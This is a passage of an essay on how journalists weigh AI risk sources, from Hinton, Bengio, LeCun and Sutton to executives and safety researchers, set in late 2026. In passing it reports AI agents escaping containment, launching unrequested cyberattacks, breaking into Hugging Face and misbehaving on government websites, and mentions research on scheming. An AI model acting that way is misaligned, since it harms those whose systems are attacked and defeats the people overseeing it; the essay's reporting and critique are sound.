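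The godfathers' forecasts are a more direct test, and they have been poor, overestimating AI in some cases and underestimating it in others. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists. In January 2022 LeCun said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text alone that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. These mistakes are weak evidence about the risk of extinction, but inventing the technology has not made either man reliable at predicting what it will do next.

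Some of their warnings are hard to prove right or wrong. When Huang said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. Three weeks later he warned Booth that AI could cause a major incident by the end of 2027, perhaps by briefly knocking out the power supply or the financial system. If no such incident happens, that won't prove him wrong, because he said only that one could. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complains that the media seldom separate what sources are in a position to know from what lies outside their expertise. He was writing about Jacob Coxon, but the complaint applies equally to Hinton, who is not an expert on power grids, when he warns of blackouts, and to LeCun on the design of sandboxes.

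Hinton and Bengio's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two friends who have discussed a question for years do not provide two independent opinions on it. In 2019 the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton* described the three winners, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, as friends and longtime collaborators. Friendship can't explain everything, since LeCun disagrees with the other two, and Bengio credits a book by Stuart Russell with making him aware of the danger. But a two-to-one split among three old colleagues does not show how opinion divides across the field.

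### What they have written about the risk

Bengio has done the most work on the risk itself. He chairs the International AI Safety Report and has a safety research programme at LawZero. In September he published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, an essay on why AI systems had recently escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. In Collins and Evans's terms, he now has contributory expertise in AI safety as well as in building AI.

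Hinton has contributed mostly through interviews and joint statements. He and Bengio co-wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* with other researchers in October 2023, and the journal Science published a revised version in 2024. The paper argues that AI could cure diseases and raise living standards, but that people could also lose control of it irreversibly. In October 2026 both men joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to record when containment fails.

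LeCun has made his case mainly in interviews, talks and social media posts. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), his closest thing to a technical answer, sketches the kind of system he wants to build, with basic drives that would be fixed in advance and that training could not alter. He has since argued that such a design would keep AI under control. The proposal deserves more attention from reporters than his opinion of Amodei, because other researchers can examine it.

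### Who disappears behind them

Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, and shared the 2024 Turing Award for it. Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, counts him with Hinton and Bengio as one of three Canadians usually called pioneers or godfathers of AI. Sutton takes LeCun's place in this trio and, like LeCun, disagrees with the other two about AI risk. When Bengio asked him to sign the letter calling for a pause, Sutton refused. He had read books by prominent people who warn about AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and found their scenarios implausible. "I look for it, and I do not see an argument," he told Brownell. He was "extremely disappointed" in Hinton and Bengio, and thought that the letters were part of a deliberate campaign to frighten people.

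Sutton would be an awkward choice for a reporter who wants a reassuring source. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he argued that AI will inevitably succeed humans as the leading form of intelligence, and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. Hinton might agree with much of the forecast, but they differ over whether it would be a catastrophe. That is partly a question of values, and a Turing Award doesn't give anyone special authority on those.

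Some people who warn about AI risk get left out too. Brownell's account of *Managing AI Risks* names only Hinton and Bengio, but the paper had more than 20 authors. Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, had won the Turing Award 18 years before they did. Dawn Song of Berkeley is a leading researcher on computer security, which matters when AI systems are breaking into other people's servers. Quoting Yao would also show readers that the worry isn't confined to North America and Britain. The usual trio of Turing winners splits two to one in favor of those who warn about the risk, and adding Sutton alone makes it a tie. If reporters counted every Turing winner mentioned here, the split would be three to two.

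Two women who led Google's work on AI ethics, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, warned about language models before Hinton did. They lost their jobs after writing a paper about the harm such models could do, particularly to marginalised groups. Brownell reports that some of Hinton's former colleagues were angry that he had not spoken up for the ethics researchers. His silence complicates the story of a lone insider who spoke out, though it has no bearing on whether he is right about extinction.

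Campaigners also use the famous names. In May 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter, emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, asking him to sign the extinction statement. The subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Brena had signed the pause letter because he was worried about lost jobs and companies taking people's data, but he thought that talk of extinction had little basis in science, and he decided not to sign the new statement. A reader who knew the pause letter only as Bengio's would not have known that people like Brena had signed it.

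### The complaint from Canadian industry

*They say Canada’s AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem* (Patriquin, 2025) reports complaints from Canadian executives who think Hinton and Bengio have given the country's AI industry a bad name. Nicole Janssen, co-founder of the AI consultancy AltaML, said the two men had attracted students to Canada and produced "an immense amount of talent", but that their gloom had left Canadians knowing less about AI and slower to adopt it. Benjamin Bergen, then the outgoing president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, said people with no optimism about the future shouldn't work in technology.

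Bengio replied that scientists have a duty to watch trends in their fields, warn the public and policymakers of significant risks, and help find solutions. He also argued that safety in advanced AI amounts to trustworthiness and reliability, which the industry needs for lasting growth.

There is little evidence that the warnings have slowed adoption. Patriquin cites a KPMG survey in which Canada ranked near the bottom for AI training and literacy, but he doesn't claim to know the cause. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings reached readers in many other countries, so they cannot easily explain why Canada in particular lags. Janssen herself told Brownell in 2023 that she was relieved Canadian policymakers were paying little attention to predictions of doom. Her firm sells AI services, so she has an interest in faster adoption.

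Patriquin's own, stronger criticism is that exaggeration does more damage when it comes from a Turing Award winner than from a columnist. In April 2023 he heard Bengio say that chatbots could become "as destructive as nuclear bombs" in as little as two years. Nothing of the kind had happened by the time Patriquin wrote. Bengio had said only that it could happen, so his forecast was not proved wrong, but his audience would probably have remembered the comparison to nuclear bombs better than the "could".

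Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a San Francisco nonprofit, made a milder complaint. She values what Hinton and Bengio do, but said that "there's only so much oxygen" they can take up, and wondered whether others should lead the discussion of other aspects of innovation. An editor could act on that suggestion without deciding whether Hinton and Bengio are right.

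## Are company executives credible witnesses to the risks of their own products?

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also warn about AI, but unlike Hinton and Bengio, they sell it. On 30 November 2026, all three companies called for limits on AI within hours of each other. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column about these calls, ended with "Maybe we should believe them." Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted the column's opening and added that perhaps the companies just wanted regulation that would block new competitors.

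### The case for believing them

Executives can see models that outsiders can't. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Few readers could have checked this. Anthropic later let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company, largely with AI's help, was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This broadly supported Amodei's claim. He presumably got the information from his staff, who would be even better sources if they were free to talk.

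Executives also decide what their companies build. When Amodei says that Anthropic will train a model in January instead of November, he is reporting his own company's decision, which no professor can know more about than he does.

The most interesting argument for believing executives is that a warning looks like an admission against interest. American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but sometimes allow one so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. An executive who says AI could escape human control invites regulation and alarms customers. VandeHei and Allen point out that most businesses have always fought limits on what they do. The warnings have also caused executives political trouble. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that even politicians who favour AI wished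 its leaders would keep quiet, and that Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary".

The argument works only if the warning hurts the speaker on balance. Critics of the companies say that it helps them.

### How a warning could be good for business

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among more than 350 people who signed the extinction statement in May 2023, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) raised the possibility that this was marketing, citing the paper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for a company head like Altman. Customers pay for AI because it is capable, so a warning that it could end civilisation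 also advertises the product. Signing was easy for the executives, since the statement committed them to nothing. But marketing can't explain why Geoffrey Hinton signed, because he had just left Google.

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "critihype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats the seller's claims about what a product can do. Someone who warns that a social network's adverts can control people's minds is repeating the sales pitch in an alarmed tone. Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists. A reporter does the same thing by repeating an executive's frightening forecast without checking whether the product has the abilities that the forecast assumes. Reporters have reason to check such claims, but the claims may still be true. OpenAI's system did break into Hugging Face, for example, even if reports of the break-in also served as advertising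 for its hacking ability.

A warning might also lead to rules that hurt competitors more than the company that asked for them. In 2023 the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers might be linked to executives' calls for more regulation. The Los Angeles Times added that social media companies such as Facebook had earlier asked for rules and then got a say in writing them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made this argument in more detail about Amodei's November plan. Audits and risk assessments are fixed costs. A big laboratory with one family of models can absorb them, Sacks wrote, but the many small companies that customise models for particular businesses can't. He called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry bending regulation to its own advantage.

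Sacks could be right about the effect of the rules even if Amodei is sincere. That effect depends on how small a model the law would cover, and Amodei has published only an early outline. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have their own reasons to worry about small models, since people can download some and customise them until few safeguards are left.

Ball objects to how the industry talks about its failures. News reports described OpenAI's system as having "gone rogue", and Ball thinks Amodei wrote about AI agents as if they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus. Such language makes it easy to forget that a company built the system and turned off its safeguards. Amodei did describe the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective", which supports Ball's complaint. But in the same paragraph he said every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and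 his November essay says the risks depend heavily on the people who build AI. His wording shifts blame away from companies more than his argument does. Reporters can avoid such wording by making OpenAI the subject of the sentence.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks executives warned of extinction to distract politicians. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, he notes that in spring 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. In his view, executives who talked about the end of civilisation made those problems look small and presented themselves as the only people who could control the technology. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and,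 seconds later, praised the industry's voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken the Act.

The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but von der Leyen may have had other reasons. Kayser-Bril also says that executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and then ignored it. That criticism is fair to Elon Musk, who signed the letter and was soon reported to be backing a rival to ChatGPT, but not to the heads of the major AI companies, who hadn't signed, as the Los Angeles Times noted. Kayser-Bril wrote in April 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, that the warnings rest more on *The Terminator* than on facts.

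### What the executives did in late 2026

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recorded how quickly Amodei's rivals agreed with the call for a slowdown he published at 10 a.m. on 12 September. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Hassabis endorsed the general direction at 7 p.m. Later that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

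If the warnings were a sales pitch to investors, they should have come before Anthropic sold its shares and faded afterwards. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the British politician Darren Jones, in a September letter calling for a treaty, mentioned claims of "marketing hype" before the share sales. Amodei published a long essay on AI risk in January, while Anthropic was negotiating a funding round of at least $25 billion, and another essay in September, two months before the share sale. But Anthropic raises money so often that almost any warning would come near a deal. By 30 November, the company had raised $81 billion and its shares had been trading for 11 days, yet Amodei's demands had become more specific. That is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, although a listed company still has reason to care about its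 share price.

If the executives wanted favourable laws, we would expect them to ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield them from lawsuits. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In October it proposed a bill that would have overridden state AI laws, although it had broadly opposed doing so. The bill counted an AI incident as catastrophic only if at least 50 people died. Curi reports that one of the company's policy officials later retreated from parts of it. The company says it opposes overriding state laws unless there are rigorous federal ones. Some state laws also define catastrophe by a number of deaths. In November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the new law shouldn't protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes these passages and strongly agrees with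 them. Sacks's theory would have predicted the October bill but not the November essay.

Berkowitz suggests that the companies may also have asked for moderate rules to avoid harsher ones, noting that the midterm elections were 51 days away and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Amodei opposes a full pause. However, the executives had asked for regulation before the September panic. Constantin's *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan by mid-July. They agreed on independent testing and an American-led body, but disagreed about Washington's role. If the executives wanted favourable laws, they hadn't got them by early December. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump had dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and Congress had passed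 nothing.

The strongest evidence for the critics is how Anthropic handled its accidents. Amodei met Trump in late September but didn't mention that Anthropic's models had caused safety incidents on government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published the details on a Friday evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says that it briefed the government once its reviews were complete. A company may benefit from warning that AI could become frighteningly powerful, but it gains little from admitting that its model misbehaved on a government website. Such an admission is therefore much closer to a statement against interest than a general warning is, and Anthropic was slower to make the admission.

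### Do costly actions settle it?

On 12 September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Twelve days later Bode (2026) wrote in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that nobody was actually slowing down. In November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Sacks still called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He could reply that six weeks is too short, or that his dare was to both companies, but he hadn't said how long a delay would satisfy him.

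A costly action is informative only if an insincere company would be less likely to take it. Suppose a reporter thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or just marketing. If a sincere company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time and a marketing-minded one 80 per cent, hearing the warning raises the chance that Anthropic is sincere from 50 to only 53 per cent. If a sincere company would delay a model 60 per cent of the time and a marketing-minded one 20 per cent, a delay raises the chance from 50 to 75 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the cost of the delay matters.

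Amodei calls a pause of six weeks "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from improving its models to safety work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens had already moved and that more than 100 others would follow, including senior leaders. Moving them may slow Anthropic's progress more than the pause does, since the first group moved indefinitely.

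Other details make the sacrifice look smaller. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but Anthropic itself is trying only 14 days. A company working at twice last year's speed could also stop all work for six weeks and still make far more progress than it did last year.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but we can't infer from this that investors thought the delay would be inexpensive. The company also disclosed that day that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack encryption standards, after a weekend of rumours about a breakthrough, and investors may have been excited about that.

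OpenAI arguably gave up more. Altman said in September that the company wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Companies postpone share sales for many reasons, and outsiders have only Altman's word that safety was the reason here. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thought Amodei's concern was genuine but wrote that "He is not worried enough to delay going public." By that standard Altman did better than Amodei, although Karpf trusts Altman less.

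An executive who keeps building could still be sincere about the risks. Each company might want everyone to slow down but fear that if it stopped alone, a less careful rival would take the lead. Amodei makes a similar argument about authoritarian states. A cynical executive would say the same, so continuing to build is weak evidence either way.

Even a large sacrifice shows only what an executive believes, and sincere people can be wrong. Showing that a warning is good marketing doesn't settle whether the risk is real either, since a company can profit from a true warning. Turing and Wiener worried about intelligent machines long before the AI industry existed, although the line above Ball's essay in Prospect called extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic was founded. A reporter would learn more about the danger from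 evidence about the models than from further study of Amodei's motives.

Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, raise an objection that applies whatever executives' motives are. They argue that the public funds and fuels this technology, and should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that call it an existential risk. Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use AI, and argues that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. A reporter could ask what the public would be able to decide, and whether the company would accept those decisions.

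### Executives who play the risk down

Companies have traditionally played down the dangers of their products. Kayser-Bril recalls that cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and chose to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In a 2026 lawsuit, experts for Meta and YouTube similarly argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction.

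Kayser-Bril contrasts these companies with the AI industry, but his argument leaves executives no way to show good faith if playing down a risk and emphasising it are equally suspicious. The difference between the products explains some of this. People buy AI because it is powerful, so warning about its dangers can help sell it in a way that warning about cigarettes can't. Critics who use the argument should still say what an honest warning would look like.

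Jensen Huang, who said that Hinton's estimate of the risk had no scientific basis, runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. A slowdown in AI development would probably reduce Nvidia's sales, so Huang has a commercial reason to reassure the public, and his reassurance is little evidence of what he believes. His criticism of the estimate may still be right, and a reporter can check it by asking Hinton how he arrived at the number.

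Executives who play down the risks could also take actions that might hurt their companies. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is practically impossible should be willing to accept full legal liability for one, and to let outsiders test new models and publish the results. Refusing wouldn't prove that they were secretly worried, because lawyers dislike unlimited liability even for remote risks.

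Many executives both warn about AI and promote its benefits. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned about AI's dangers while urging people to "avoid doomerism", and in September he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. Lawmakers complained to Curi that executives switch between predicting prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Both forecasts assume an extremely capable product, so a reporter should ask for the same evidence in either case.

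### What to cite an executive for

A reporter can rely on an executive alone for what the company has decided, what it plans to do and what laws it wants. An executive's admission that something specific went wrong is usually enough too, though the reporter should ask when it happened, when the company found out and whom it told.

Claims about how safe a product is need outside evidence. Anthropic told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", a comparison that only someone who has tested several companies' models could confirm. The same article mentioned a report that Britain's AI Security Institute hadn't had access to one of Anthropic's models before its release. Outside evaluators also have limits. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that the evaluator METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because it is too small and too dependent on access that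 the company can withdraw. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Journalists who cite an evaluator should therefore say who arranged its access and who could end it.

Forecasts need outside evidence too. Bode called the executives' comments baseless, which is too strong for Amodei's prediction about agents taking over the internet, since he based it on the Hugging Face break-in. But going from one break-in to taking over the whole internet would require several more steps, and a network security researcher who doesn't work for an AI company could say how plausible they are. A reporter covering the effects of a proposed law could call a small developer who would have to comply with it.

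Executives' accounts of their own sacrifices are also worth checking. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who has written about the company at length, says it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't. A reporter could ask Amodei which decisions he means and roughly how much Anthropic gave up in each.

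Journalists should state a speaker's stake next to the claim it affects. The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief*, a Financial Times story about Amodei's January essay, mentioned Anthropic's funding talks only in the last paragraph, which many readers never reach. One clause would have been enough: "Amodei, whose company is seeking at least $25 billion from investors, said…" The best clause depends on the subject. In a story about regulation, it would be more useful to say that Anthropic could afford the audits more easily than a start-up could. Huang could be described as someone "whose company sells chips to AI developers", and Sacks as "a venture capitalist".

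Reporters should also be careful with the verb they use to attribute a statement. "Admitted" implies that the statement is true and that the speaker was reluctant to make it. That is fair when a company discloses a break-in, but "said" is better for a forecast about the end of the world.

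## Why are working safety researchers rarely quoted?

Working safety researchers, whose daily job is making AI systems safe or controllable, would be obvious people for a reporter to call, because executives learn much of what they know about a model's dangers from the staff who test it. These researchers seem to be in the news less often than executives and the godfathers of AI, but nobody appears to have counted how often each group is featured.

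### Is the complaint true?

The existing counts of quoted sources can't settle this question because they mostly sort people by employer, and safety researchers work in every sector. The Reuters Institute compared industry with academia, and Barakat also looked at civil society. Under these categories, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic would count as industry, a university professor who studies AI safety as academia, and someone who tests models at the nonprofit METR probably as civil society.

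The closest evidence comes from a Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which examined 74 opinion pieces about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, more than any other group. Computer science was the authors' most common field, but none of the computer scientists wrote about long-term risk. This only loosely supports the complaint that working safety researchers are rarely quoted, because the study covered people who wrote their own articles, not people whom reporters quoted, and most computer scientists don't work on safety.

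Safety research is also a small field, so even reporters who picked AI specialists at random would rarely quote its members. A fairer test would measure how often stories about the dangers of AI quote someone who studies those dangers. No one seems to have done this, and individual stories vary. In 2023 the BBC quoted Dan Hendrycks, who directs a safety research organisation. Veiga's 2026 story for the Associated Press quoted Jacob Coxon, who had not worked on safety, but no named researcher who had. It is reasonable to guess that safety researchers are rarely quoted, but there is little evidence for it. There is better evidence that they face obstacles.

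### What keeps them out of stories

Many safety researchers work for the companies whose models they study, and those companies restrict what they can publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee recalls an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. People who expected a refusal became reluctant to start projects. A former OpenAI researcher told the newsletter that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. These recollections are anonymous and concern papers and posts, not calls from reporters. But a company that checks blog posts so closely is unlikely to let its researchers speak freely to the press.

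Until May 2024, leaving OpenAI didn't necessarily free people to talk either. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all the shares they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars. Her report appeared days after two prominent safety researchers, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left. According to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he hadn't known about it. The provision could still keep former employees quiet without being enforced, because those who complied couldn't tell whether the company would have taken their shares.

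Within a week, OpenAI had released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. This probably mattered for Coxon in 2026. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year and still owned OpenAI shares when he criticised both companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Under the old terms, he might have had to choose between keeping his shares and criticising OpenAI.

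In many sciences, journals and university press offices tell reporters which papers are coming and who can explain them. Safety researchers often bypass both. They post papers on arXiv, which hosts research before peer review, or write essays for LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual academic venues. One was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, a group that doesn't include reporters. When a company publishes results on its blog, its press office can bring them to reporters, but that office's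 job is to promote the company.

It is partly by choice that working safety researchers are rarely quoted. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, researchers, executives and policymakers discussed AI safety in private for years, and often prioritized access to insiders over talking to the public.

The work is also hard to explain briefly. Filan (2025), in *38.4*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety, interviewed Shakeel Hashim, the journalist behind Transformer, who gave the example of compute thresholds, rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Hashim said that plenty of people had good reasons for supporting them, but hardly anyone had explained those reasons well in a short form. Experiments are even harder to explain briefly. Transformer quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims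 of its own. The paper warns that researchers who are worried about AI may read too much into such behaviour, as scientists studying ape language did 50 years ago. A careful researcher will want to say how artificial the test was and what else could explain the result, but a news story may have room for only one sentence.

Other researchers are reluctant to talk to journalists because they fear being misquoted. *why talk to journalists*, a LessWrong post by a reporter who covers AI, argues that misquotation is rarer than they think and that they have generalised too much from "the Cade Metz incident". This presumably refers to a 2021 New York Times article by Metz about Slate Star Codex, a blog with many readers in the field, many of whom thought the article unfair. In the reporter's experience, mistakes tend to occur in the passages that get least scrutiny, such as a hurried explanation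 of how a language model works, and these are seldom the parts a source cares about most. A commenter asked whether it would be honest to keep typing true statements into a program that reversed one in ten of them. Another, who often talks to Metz despite a low opinion of his work, advised people to make their own recording and get permission to publish it.

The reporter also argued that a single quotation can change a story. In a CNN article about a suicide involving ChatGPT, an anonymous former OpenAI employee linked the death to wider safety problems. Without that source, the journalist might not have seen the connection, or might have lacked the authority to assert it.

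Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the technology's future, has had better experiences with journalists than many of her colleagues. In *talking to journalists*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, she wonders whether she meets different reporters, or whether people who want to learn about surveys arrive in a cooperative mood. She isn't much troubled that a reporter might lie about her: "That seems like a them problem?" She adds that she might feel differently if she had information she really needed to hide. Researchers at AI companies usually do have such information, so her confidence may not reassure them much.

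Some of the field's institutions have encouraged caution with journalists. In *Revisiting EA's media policy*, a member of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much safety research, recalls helping to turn a journalist away from a hotel where other members were staying. Nobody had ordered this, but the Centre for Effective Altruism had published articles advising against engaging with journalists. The journalist wrote his story anyway. The member thought it ended with a complaint when it might have ended with an engaged account of what people were doing inside.

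Finally, many reporters don't know whom to call. Hashim told Filan that there were too few AI reporters for the amount of news, and that many journalists treated the ideas of people in the field as "kooky". He was then working at Tarbell, a nonprofit that trains and funds journalists who cover AI, and said it spent a lot of time introducing them to experts they might not otherwise meet. Even Hashim, who wrote about AI policy every week, said he found it interesting to meet so many technical researchers at the workshop where he was talking to Filan. Asking a professor for names may not have helped. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe".

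### Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, California time, Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI did not grasp the stakes, while people at Anthropic did but believed they had to win the race because no one else would behave responsibly.

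He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting fear in private. If he is right, reporters who do reach these people hear a milder version of what they think. An outsider can't easily check this, though later events gave it some support.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, a figure that needs careful reading. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on how people can supervise AI systems, then posted in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards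 better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

The Associated Press's first story, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so the number of people was probably much smaller. By 13 September the count had reached 169 million. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put this at 28 times the figure for Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

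Articles about Coxon varied in how much they said about his former job. Nolan called him an engineer who had researched how to train models, and City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* also mentioned model training. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* specified pretraining. Huamani wrote only that he had done "research" at the two companies, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called him an "AI researcher". Readers who hear that a researcher has quit over safety will naturally assume that he worked on safety, and neither Nolan nor City AM explained that Coxon didn't.

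He has worked on pretraining at two companies, so he knows how quickly models are improving and what colleagues say informally. He is less well placed to judge whether alignment methods will work, which is why Hubinger and Marks were so useful. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it.

### What reporters asked, and what they left out

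Some reports barely identified the two safety researchers. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), a longer version of the Associated Press story, referred to them only as "two current Anthropic employees" who agreed with Coxon, but named and quoted Senator Bernie Sanders, who also agreed with him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) named Hubinger but described him only as a current employee, so its readers couldn't tell that he ran the research most relevant to the warning.

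Other outlets led with Hubinger, mainly because he put a number on the risk of AI killing everyone. CBS News used it in the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than", which turned a lower limit into an estimate. A BBC report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), called Hubinger a "top safety researcher" and included his caveat that current models pose a low risk. It also noted that he hadn't explained how AI might wipe people out.

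The headlines were about the odds of extinction, though Hubinger is much better placed to judge whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios, Nolan and City AM all included his remark about the plan, but none of them asked what a plan would contain or which experiments had gone badly. As far as readers can tell, they took his words and Marks's from X and interviewed neither man. Anthropic may not have allowed interviews, but another safety researcher, at a university or a nonprofit, could have answered the same questions.

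Coxon did give interviews, which a PR firm reportedly booked. In one of the more useful ones, with Axios, he said he had left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried about what competitive pressure would lead it to do later. This is much narrower than "neither company is acting responsibly", and most people who saw the original post will not have read the interview.

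On television, Coxon spoke about subjects further from what he knew. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) describes broadcasters racing to put him on air, where he talked about bioweapons and a million drones activating at once. The column adds that the journalists covering AI "have little idea how serious that threat is", which is a good reason for them to call several specialists. Gizmodo labelled him an "AI doomlord", and The Information called him a doomsayer in its headline, *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*.

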